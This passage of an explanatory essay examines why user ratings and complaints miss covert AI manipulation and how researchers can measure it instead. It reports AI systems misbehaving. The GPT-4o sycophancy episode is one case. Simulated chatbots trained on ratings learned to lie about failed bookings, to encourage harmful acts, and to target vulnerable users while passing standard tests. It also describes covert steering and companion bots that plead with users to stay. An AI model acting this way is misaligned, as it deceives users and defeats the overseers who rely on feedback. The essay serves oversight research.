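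A disappointing book is even harder to trace to covert steering. A reader who gives up on a novel halfway can easily blame the novel, and will never know whether they would have finished one of the others. Salvi and colleagues had planned to send participants the books they had chosen, but paid them the retail price instead because of practical problems. Participants who did not then buy the book could not be disappointed by reading it.

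The experiment did test another late signal, learning that somebody had paid for a recommendation. After participants chose between the book and the dollar, the researchers revealed the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, then let them choose again. Among people who had used the persuading chatbot, 26 of the about 152 who had kept their book switched to the dollar, and five switched the other way. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuading chatbot. It fell by 1.2 points with the search page, a drop that could be due to chance.

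Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance. But the share also fell by 3.2 points with the chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first, so some people may have objected to the sponsorship itself, or taken the second offer as a hint to reconsider. The share fell as much in the labelled group as in the unlabelled ones, even though the labels had already identified the sponsored books. People in the labelled group apparently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

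Even so, about five in six of the people who had kept a book from the persuading chatbot stood by their choice. They may have liked the book regardless of who promoted it. Researchers also told them about the sponsorship within minutes and named the books. An ordinary customer would have to learn of it from a leak or a news story, and by then might not remember what the chatbot had recommended.

A changed opinion seldom leads to an event that would reveal the steering, such as a missing parcel or a subscription charge. Some of the essay writers were told right after finishing that the AI had been biased, rather than discovering it themselves, and their attitudes still stayed shifted.

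## What ratings and complaints catch and miss

If a chatbot steers a reader towards a sponsored novel, the reader has little reason to complain, but a user whose AI companion begs them to stay may complain within minutes. Companies learn about such experiences through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, report forms and surveys, and people can also go to regulators and courts. All these channels except surveys depend on every step of the reporting chain, so two equally harmful systems can look very different to the people overseeing them.

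### Two equal harms with unequal complaints

The table uses invented numbers to follow two manipulative tactics through the chain. One is overt pressure, such as guilt-tripping a user who wants to leave, and the other is covert steering.

| | Overt pressure | Covert steering |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Feel that something is wrong | 60%, or 6,000 | 2%, or 200 |
| Blame the AI, if they feel it | 70%, or 4,200 | 50%, or 100 |
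| Report it, if they blame the AI | 5%, or 210 | 5%, or 5 |

An overseer who counted reports would think overt pressure was 42 times worse than steering. Nearly all of that gap comes from the first step, where people are 30 times as likely to notice pressure as steering. The second step multiplies the gap by another 1.4.

An easier report form would raise both counts without changing the ratio between them. If half of the people who blamed the AI reported it, the counts would rise to 2,100 and 50, which is still a ratio of 42. Surveying everyone harmed would remove the reporting step and give counts of 4,200 and 100, which is the same ratio. The overseer could correct the counts by dividing each by its reporting rate (5 ÷ 0.0005 = 10,000), but to learn that only 2% of people notice covert steering, the overseer would first have to find the other 98% some other way.

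Mistaken complaints make the smaller count even harder to interpret. Suppose a million people use each system, and one in 10,000 complains of manipulation that never happened. That adds 100 complaints to each count, bringing the totals to 310 for the overt system and 105 for the covert one. The overt system now draws only about three times as many complaints, and the overseer of the covert system has to find five valid complaints among 105.

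### What each channel requires of users

Users can give a thumbs-down with one click, without knowing what bothered them. But if a manipulated user is content and presses thumbs-up, the company records the manipulation as good service, whereas a count of complaints would only miss it. Claude users, for example, gave higher than average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs.

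Before filling in a report form, a user has to decide that what happened was a harm. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, participants used the "Report Harm" button only for technical problems. People who recognise manipulation may also respond to it without reporting it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes people who noticed ChatGPT's flattery and blamed its training, a business decision to keep people engaged, or users themselves. Some stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. The company would see that they were sending fewer messages but wouldn't know the reason.

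People who have quit an app no longer see its rating or complaint buttons. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year, 108 of the 439 who responded had stopped using chatbots. An overseer would want to know why they left, and could ask them only through a survey that follows people outside the app.

Surveys also reach contented users and can be given months after a conversation. But they can't reveal influence that people haven't noticed. In the invented example, 9,900 of the 10,000 people the AI covertly steered would sincerely answer that it had done them no harm.

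Complaining to a regulator takes more effort than rating an answer, and suing takes far more, since a plaintiff has to show an injury and what caused it. But a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. Someone other than the user can also sue. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August after reading his conversations with ChatGPT. Relatives look for a cause after a death, but people are unlikely to search a friend's chat history because the friend has come to favour standardised testing.

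### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

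The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. The episode therefore can't show how sycophantic the ratings alone would have made the model.

Ratings misled OpenAI again when it decided to release the update. It had given the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

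OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

Users' ratings helped cause the problem that their complaints later helped end. OpenAI does not explain why the ratings and complaints disagreed. An average rating can hide a minority who dislike the change, and that minority becomes a large number of people once everyone has the new model. A user may also enjoy one compliment and find the tenth ridiculous. ChatGPT's users could also compare the new model with the previous version, which they could not have done in the same way if it had drifted gradually towards flattery.

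In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help with harms people come to regret, such as sending a message that didn't sound like them, but it would do little for someone who is still grateful months later for a false belief. OpenAI also made promises that depend less on users, saying it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and block a release over testers' doubts even when ratings looked good.

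### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported far worse behaviour in simulations. Language models played users who gave a chatbot, a version of Llama 3, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

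Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and to agree with political views, however extreme. In another setting, it tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it for themselves, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then set up the therapy-like chats so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in the conversation, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on it. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

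When only 2% of users are vulnerable, an overseer who relied on feedback would have trouble detecting this, because the other 98% have nothing to report and the 2% like the answers they get. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did no better in this case, since the chatbot scored the same on them after training as before.

The researchers designed these simulated users to reward harmful answers. In one setting, users who took a harmful action had a good experience and so rated the chatbot well, which Williams and colleagues concede was unrealistic. The experiments show what training on ratings can do if some real users reward harmful answers, but not how many do. Some users thanked Claude for confirming their suspicions, which suggests that at least some do.

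Companies do use such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared answers by how engaging they were. Data on users' own reactions stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, and Nie and colleagues consider it an open question how to use it well in reinforcement learning. But Meta still selected training examples using predicted thumbs-ups and the predicted chance that a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. A good joke would score well on that second measure, but so would a teaser such as "before you go, I want to say one more thing". In week-long tests, seven of eight new models increased engagement, and one of them increased engagement depth by 19.4%. The tests compared engagement, so they can't show whether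 people were glad of the extra conversation.

### When other people's approval changes the advice

Ratings from users who want reassurance can also affect people who don't. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a small language model to comfort simulated users and rewarded it according to their emotional reactions. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from none to half and did not tell the model which ones they were.

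They tested the result on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Readers had judged half of the writers to be at fault. Before training, the model cleared 34% of these writers of any blame, according to one of the two AI judges that labelled its replies. For every ten percentage points of reassurance-seekers among the training users, this figure rose by three to four points. At a share of one half, that comes to

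34% + 5 × 3.1 points ≈ 50%

Training without any reassurance-seekers left the figure where it was.

The model cleared more people in both groups, those at fault and those not, but the gap between the groups stayed about the same, so it could still distinguish them. When at-fault writers asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, its tendency to clear them still rose by 11 points, only slightly less than the 13-point rise when they made no such request.

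This differs from what Williams and colleagues found, probably because their chatbot could identify which users to exploit. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a model with information about what each user wanted, it also began to treat users differently from one another. It judged at least 96% of the users who sought reassurance to be not at fault, whether or not they were, and became stricter with the others.

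If real chatbots learn in the same way, people who want candid advice get less of it because other users have rewarded reassurance. They are unlikely to complain, since they never see the answer the model would otherwise have given. The main evidence is from one small model and one kind of simulated user. Five of six usable models that other developers had released after similar training were also more likely than their original versions to tell at-fault writers who had asked for honesty that they were not to blame. But those models had changed in other ways too, and one of the two that the researchers had singled out in advance did not clearly show the effect.

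### What remains after complaints fall

Suppose one company uses both tactics from the invented example, on different people, and removes the overt pressure after reading its complaints. Complaints fall 98%, from 215 to 5, while the number of people harmed falls by half, from 20,000 to 10,000. If the company then makes up for the lost engagement with a second covert tactic, as harmful as the first, complaints rise to 10, still 95% lower than at the start, but 20,000 people are again being harmed.

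This is a selection effect. A company that removes only what users complain about will be left with the manipulative tactics whose effects they don't feel, even if nobody there wants to manipulate anyone. Removing the overt tactic was still worthwhile because it spared 10,000 people, but a 98% fall in complaints does not show that harm fell by the same amount.

Training can produce the same effect without anyone choosing a new tactic. Williams and colleagues tried to fix their booking chatbot by having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Travellers will discover a false confirmation at the airport, but users who decide to stay at home may never learn that the booking tool had failed. The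 filter was an AI model, but a filter based on users' complaints would also have removed the lie more readily than the question about the weather.

The chance that people notice a tactic can also change. Once users hear that chatbots flatter people, more of them may look for flattery, so complaints could rise even as flattery declines. A company that judged its progress by complaints would then conclude that its improvements had failed.

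### Who shares their chats

Conversations contain evidence that users haven't noticed, but researchers outside the companies usually depend on volunteers to share them. In their first survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their chat histories. Donors had to export their conversations with a browser extension and could remove anything sensitive first. About one in five participants (237 of 1,131) donated.

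Zhang and colleagues found that people were more likely to donate if they had used chatbots for longer, were single, confided more in chatbots or had lower well-being. Single people had about 50% higher odds of donating, other things being equal. According to the published text, donors also used chatbots more intensively, but in the table it refers to, heavier users were less likely to donate.

The share of donated chats that show a problem is therefore a poor estimate of the share among all users' chats. It may be too high, because unhappy people donated more, or too low, if the heaviest users held back. The researchers corrected statistically for differences between donors and other users, but the correction depends on how well they modelled the decision to donate.

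The donated chats still revealed companionship use that the survey had largely missed. Few participants had named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship. The paper also gives a figure of 47.8% for donors who hadn't named companionship as their main use, which is hard to reconcile with 92.9% overall. Even the lower figure suggests that many people who come for entertainment also seek company, although a single romantic role-play doesn't make companionship someone's main purpose.

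### Harms that complaints exposed first

Complaints are better evidence that a harm exists than of how common it is. The five reports in the invented example can't be used to compare two systems, but a safety team could start an investigation from one of them. De Freitas and colleagues similarly designed an experiment around participants' Reddit posts about a clingy chatbot.

Users can also report a problem that nobody has thought to test for. In April 2025, none of OpenAI's many release checks tested for sycophancy, but ordinary users could still describe what was wrong. Standard tests also missed how training had changed the models in both sets of simulations.

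Users and their families also helped reveal the delusions that develop in long chats. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, cites reports of conversations in which users said they were frightened or unsure what was happening to them, and the chatbot kept affirming their interpretation. Relatives who later read the conversations described how users had come to treat ordinary supportive phrases as evidence for that interpretation. Researchers could study the logs of 19 such people because the users or their families had already recognised the harm.

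In these cases, somebody could make a comparison. ChatGPT's users remembered last week's model, and the relatives knew what the person had been like before. The people whom a writing assistant nudged towards standardised testing had neither comparison available.

### Laws that depend on awareness or complaint

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act covers manipulation that people don't notice, which includes most covert steering. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

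According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the ban covers both subliminal techniques, which people are unaware of by definition, and manipulation that people notice but can't resist. It does not require intent. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns to manipulate because it can win human approval that way, as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations did. The guidelines are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out.

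The person affected usually can't say what they would otherwise have decided, and the European Commission does not require them to. Authorities can make an objective assessment from scientific knowledge and evidence of how the system affects people, without waiting for harm to happen. An experiment with a control group could supply such evidence.

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes more cases from the ban than awareness does. The guidelines mention a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent, and say that psychological harm can build up before anyone sees it. A chatbot that steered millions of readers towards slightly worse novels would probably escape the ban, even though the guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant.

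Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, which can also investigate without a complaint. A consumer group with evidence from another source could therefore complain on behalf of people who have noticed nothing.

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would go further in consumer law. Article 10 would ban online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and a blacklist would prohibit certain designs outright. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists some of these designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The ban on repeated attempts might cover a companion that keeps pleading after a goodbye, but is less likely to cover one that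 offers to say one more thing. Like complaints, a blacklist covers tricks that people already recognise, so it can miss the ones they don't.

Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, mainly objects to Article 17. The article recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but largely requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered but rejected turning these features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models. An off switch may work well for use that people regret. In the phone-limit experiment, most people who could limit their own use did so. But people have to notice a problem before they look for the switch.

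California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled about it. The participants who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" already knew that she was an AI, so they would have learned nothing from this notice. Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if they suffered an injury because the company broke the law, so they have to notice the harm, blame the chatbot and connect it to a specific breach.

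From July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which they can count from their own records without relying on complaints. That figure will cover people who express suicidal thoughts, but not a cheerful user whose AI companion has persuaded them to stop seeing their friends.

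## Measuring influence without relying on users to notice it

A company that waits for complaints learns only about harms that users recognise. Researchers can measure other harms by asking users how lonely they feel or which policy they favour, then comparing their answers with those of people who were not exposed to the influence. Complaints would have missed the effect of a biased autocomplete, since most people who wrote with it denied that it had influenced them. Their answers about standardized testing still showed that their views had shifted.

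*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's opinions of an AI were a poor guide to its influence. When the AI used personal information to tailor its case, people ranked their options differently on all three measures, with odds ratios of 2.0 to 2.5. (An odds ratio of 2 raises a 50% chance to about 67%.) But the researchers detected no matching change in nearly all of the ratings people gave the AI for qualities such as trust and likeability. A company that asked only whether users trusted the AI would have concluded that the tailoring made no difference.

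### Asking the same questions before and after

To measure a change of opinion, researchers ask people what they think, randomly choose who will use the AI, and ask everyone again afterwards. Then

effect = (after − before, with the AI) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose support for a policy rises from 3.0 to 3.5 on a five-point scale among people who used the AI, and from 3.0 to 3.1 in the control group. Subtracting the control group's change gives an effect of 0.4 points and removes the influence of the week's news and of answering the same question twice. Participants only have to know their current opinion, not whether the AI changed it.

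Small effects are expensive to measure. For a single round of questions, a common rule of thumb is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 180 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600. Also questioning people beforehand reduces these numbers, because researchers can then account for existing differences.

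Averages can also hide influence. A flattering chatbot that makes a policy's supporters more supportive and its opponents more hostile could leave average support unchanged, so researchers need to check how extreme and how certain people's answers are. Researchers will also miss any change they didn't ask about.

Repeating the questions weeks later shows whether a shift lasted, and can catch effects that take time to appear. But people drop out, and if more drop out of one group than the other, the groups may no longer be comparable.

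Researchers can also ask about outcomes, such as whether someone returned a purchase, apologised to a friend or followed the advice they got. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications, a pattern the researchers could find without asking anyone whether the AI had influenced them. The wording matters because some questions still rely on people to notice the AI's influence. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, which people can report without thinking about AI, and emotional dependence on chatbots, which they can report only if they connect their feelings to the chatbot. Outcome questions also need a control group, because purchases disappoint people and friendships end for reasons unrelated to AI.

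### Taking people off chatbots for a while

Many people already use AI every day, so researchers can't observe them before their first exposure, but they can pay a random group to stop. Zhao and colleagues did this with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026, adapting the design of the social media deactivation trials. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks, and the control group gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

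Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the control group. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported statistics, runs from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person, but their working hours, mood and general well-being did not reliably change.

Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so few would have had reason to connect it with loneliness. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. Some people had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using an AI. If the AI had been replacing such conversations, that is a drawback of using it, but not manipulation. Having people take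 a break from AI measures all the effects of access to it together, so it can't separate the effects of manipulation from those of convenience.

Two weeks after the break, the two-week group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, differences that had not been significant when the break ended. But only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the control group answered this survey. If the control group members who didn't answer were less lonely than those who did, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. The two-week group said they were using AI much less than the control group, but usage data from the 326 people who shared it showed no reliable difference.

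The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most dependent users. Daily time spent on AI made no difference to the effect on loneliness, but people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI had become more deeply embedded in these users' routines.

A break may also make people aware of a dependence they had overlooked. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and keep a diary. Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take. Some put work off until the study ended, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". All ten said that using language models had hindered their skills. They also felt more ownership of what they produced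 alone. The study had no control group, and participants had to write at least five diary entries a day about moments when they wanted to use a model, which would make almost anyone more conscious of the habit.

In a four-day break, people may also mostly experience the inconvenience of stopping. Several participants avoided asking colleagues for help because they feared being a burden, although some who did ask found people more helpful than the AI. A longer break gives people time to rebuild the habit of asking each other for help. In the two-week trial, the gap in daily social contact between the groups widened over time.

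People who quit by choice are a weaker comparison, because whatever made them quit may also affect how they feel. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis of Character.AI users without the 108 who had stopped using chatbots, the main results held, but two direct links between earlier use and later well-being became statistically significant.

In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered a trial that runs the experiment in reverse. They will encourage some people to have daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days while others carry on as usual, and will measure both real-life interactions and felt loneliness.

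Taking a break from AI is a poor way to detect changed opinions. Someone whose view of fracking shifted while writing an essay with AI in March may still hold the new view after a fortnight without AI in May. To detect the change, researchers need to compare people's answers with their earlier ones or with those of a group that never used the tool.

### Transcripts, relatives and doctors

An audit of transcripts can find manipulative messages whether or not users noticed them. For example, software can search for offers of "one more thing" after a goodbye. According to the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI used software to analyze nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, with no human readers to protect privacy, and combined this analysis with surveys of some users. The surveys matter because a transcript doesn't show how the person felt or what they did next. It also doesn't show what they would have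 chosen otherwise. Some steering also looks harmless in a transcript, such as the flat descriptions that the book chatbot gave of novels it wasn't promoting.

Public posts can supply some of the missing history. The study of Replika users that HIIT describes compared what nearly 2,000 people wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app, using similar users as a comparison group. The researchers found that signs of distress increased, without asking anyone about their feelings. But people may start using a companion just as their lives are getting worse, and matching them with similar users can't fully rule that out.

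Relatives and doctors can notice changes that the user explains away. *Position* retells a press account of someone whose speculative late-night chat grew into an all-consuming story, while their sleep and eating deteriorated over days. Anyone living with that person could have seen the change. Asking relatives takes little effort, but it intrudes on the user's privacy. It also works badly for people who live alone and for detecting slight changes of opinion, and relatives can mistake a harmless hobby for an illness.

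### Ratings given after the outcome

Companies could also keep asking users for ratings but wait until users know how things turned out. A user who rates shopping advice immediately has to predict whether the product will suit them, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction:

immediate rating ≈ value of the outcome the user expects after hearing the AI

hindsight rating ≈ value of the outcome that follows

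Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for raising expectations. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems optimise for it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could hurt people, so they used a second language model to simulate the consequences. A simulated customer talked to a chatbot, decided what to buy and learned whether the product met their needs before rating the chatbot. The outcome was simulated without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot could not improve its rating by making the product sound better. Their theoretical analysis finds that this protection holds even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

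As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, simulated customers became steadily more satisfied, while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. When one customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, this chatbot falsely said that two of the televisions had it, while a chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person had a requirement to meet, chose from a set of questions, read answers the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, learned whether the product met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret. They scored the value of each outcome from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing.

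| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings were nearly the same for a chatbot that misled people and one that mostly didn't. The ratings were correlated with the value of people's decisions for the second chatbot, which was trained on hindsight, but not for the first. A company can't tell from the ratings alone which kind of chatbot it has.

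The method suits shopping because whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. The researchers also set the requirement, so the chatbot could not change what people wanted. People who didn't buy anything got no new information before the second rating, so that rating would not show whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Training on hindsight feedback from the shopping task also made the model less prone to invent facts elsewhere, but its score on a sycophancy test improved only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

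*Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users, recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. It also proposes learning from behaviour such as purchases, returns and cancellations. People are often polite to chatbots, as many were to the companion that wouldn't let them leave, but few would keep an unwanted purchase for that reason. The paper leaves open whether this approach would work over long periods. Returns also come late, and they don't show whether a chatbot has influenced someone's opinions. *Position* adds that companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and would find it hard to turn them into the frequent signals that training needs.

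### Reliance that a person would endorse on reflection

Someone has to decide which outcomes count as good. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, leaves much of this decision to the user. It says that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code but doesn't want to learn to write it can rely on Claude without harm. The reliance is harder to justify if they have said they want to become a better programmer. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, the document asks Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

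Whether users endorse a habit on reflection is a better standard than whether they're satisfied with it, because people can enjoy a habit they don't endorse. It also doesn't depend on users complaining. But the influence may already have shaped their reflection. For example, a chatbot might persuade a user that their friends are holding them back. The user may then think carefully about relying on the chatbot and approve.

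Philosophers and economists met this problem earlier, in debates about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, defends the test in his title and sees little difficulty when people had a clear goal beforehand, or when a nudge helps them with a self-control problem they acknowledge. The test is harder to apply when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, who is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover, likes it and doesn't switch. In a parallel world, she starts with an expensive, comprehensive plan and likes that one just as much, so her approval can't show which plan is better for her.

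*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for an AI system gradually moving users' wishes towards its own objectives and then appearing to serve those wishes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement mathematically as approval judged by the preferences a person has at a chosen final time, so the result depends on which time is chosen. A person deep in a delusion might endorse months of conversations that they would condemn a year later.

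Asking people both before and after an interaction is only a partial remedy. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers someone who prefers to stay childless until a government nudges them into adopting, and who then comes to love the child and is glad it happened. Requiring their approval beforehand as well would rule out this nudge, but Pettigrew does not think that solves the general problem. For AI, one difficulty is that many people have no earlier view to consult, like a writer who had never thought about fracking. Requiring approval beforehand would also block good influence, such as an argument that someone didn't want to hear but later recognised as correct.

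### Better conditions for reflection

An overseer could tell people about the influence before asking whether they endorse it. Askell and colleagues apply a similar idea to Claude's conduct. They treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or if it expects the person to be upset on learning of the influence. Pettigrew separates being glad of a choice from being glad of having been nudged into it. A reader may like a novel and still resent that it was secretly promoted to them, so an overseer should ask about both the choice and the nudge.

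Disclosure works better for some kinds of influence than for others. A reader who learns that a sponsor paid for a book recommendation can reconsider the book. The essay writers who learned that their autocomplete was biased kept their shifted opinions, so any approval they gave after disclosure would still have come partly from the bias.

Asking users after a break helps in different cases. Someone who has been away from an AI companion for a month is no longer hearing its pleas to stay, and the first discomfort of stopping has probably eased. They can compare life with and without it from experience. But they may also have forgotten what they valued about it, and a false belief it gave them could easily outlast the month.

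A more direct way to address changed beliefs is to compare users with people who never used the AI. Suppose researchers randomly give half of a group an AI adviser for six months, then tell everyone exactly how it works. If 70% of the users and 40% of the others approve of relying on it that way (these numbers are invented), the experience changed the answers of at least 30 in every 100 users. This resembles Sunstein's suggestion to look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively.

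The users' approval could still be worth something despite the gap, because they know what the adviser is like, while the others have only a description. Similarly, people who have never learned an instrument are poor judges of whether practice is worthwhile. A small gap would be more reassuring, because it would mean that approval depended little on exposure. Sunstein's other suggestion, measuring people's welfare directly, helps when the groups disagree. If the users approve of the adviser but are lonelier and in more debt than the control group, their approval deserves less weight. Such comparisons will get harder to make because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the number of people who don't use AI is shrinking.

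### Privacy and adults' own judgment

The methods that reveal the most about individuals are also the most intrusive. A before-and-after survey can be run without transcripts, while an audit may process confessions that people would not make to a friend. Having software analyse the conversations instead of people reduces the exposure, but the company still holds them and can analyse them again for another purpose. Linking conversations to survey answers reveals even more. Contacting relatives could be worse, since some people confide in a chatbot because they can't confide in their family. An overseer usually needs only group averages to decide whether a design is harmful. It can therefore start with volunteers in a randomised trial and reserve access to individual conversations for specific, serious risks.

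Overseers who measure AI's influence may also be tempted to overrule the people it affects. If a trial finds that AI users are 0.1 standard deviations lonelier, some users may reasonably accept that to save hours of work. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing assistants that support contact between people, and don't recommend giving up AI. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and to respect their right to make decisions within their own lives.

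The phrase "would endorse on reflection" can conceal paternalism, because usually nobody asks the person. Whoever imagines what the person would conclude has to decide which of their habits of thought to correct. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could be nudged to pay £200. Whether they would approve on reflection depends partly on whether it is irrational to care much less about one's future self, and experts disagree about that. A safety team that dislikes AI companions could similarly decide that no clear-thinking adult would want one.

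Sunstein accepts a mild paternalism about means, like a satnav that picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver. Overseers of AI could likewise judge a system against goals that users stated before they began, such as learning to program or getting to bed by eleven. When users have stated no goal, an overseer can still act on the system's conduct. For example, a company can stop its shopping assistant from secretly favouring sponsors without overruling users' preferences. Taking an AI companion away from adults who know about its effects and still want it would overrule them, and would need much stronger evidence of harm than a small difference in average loneliness.
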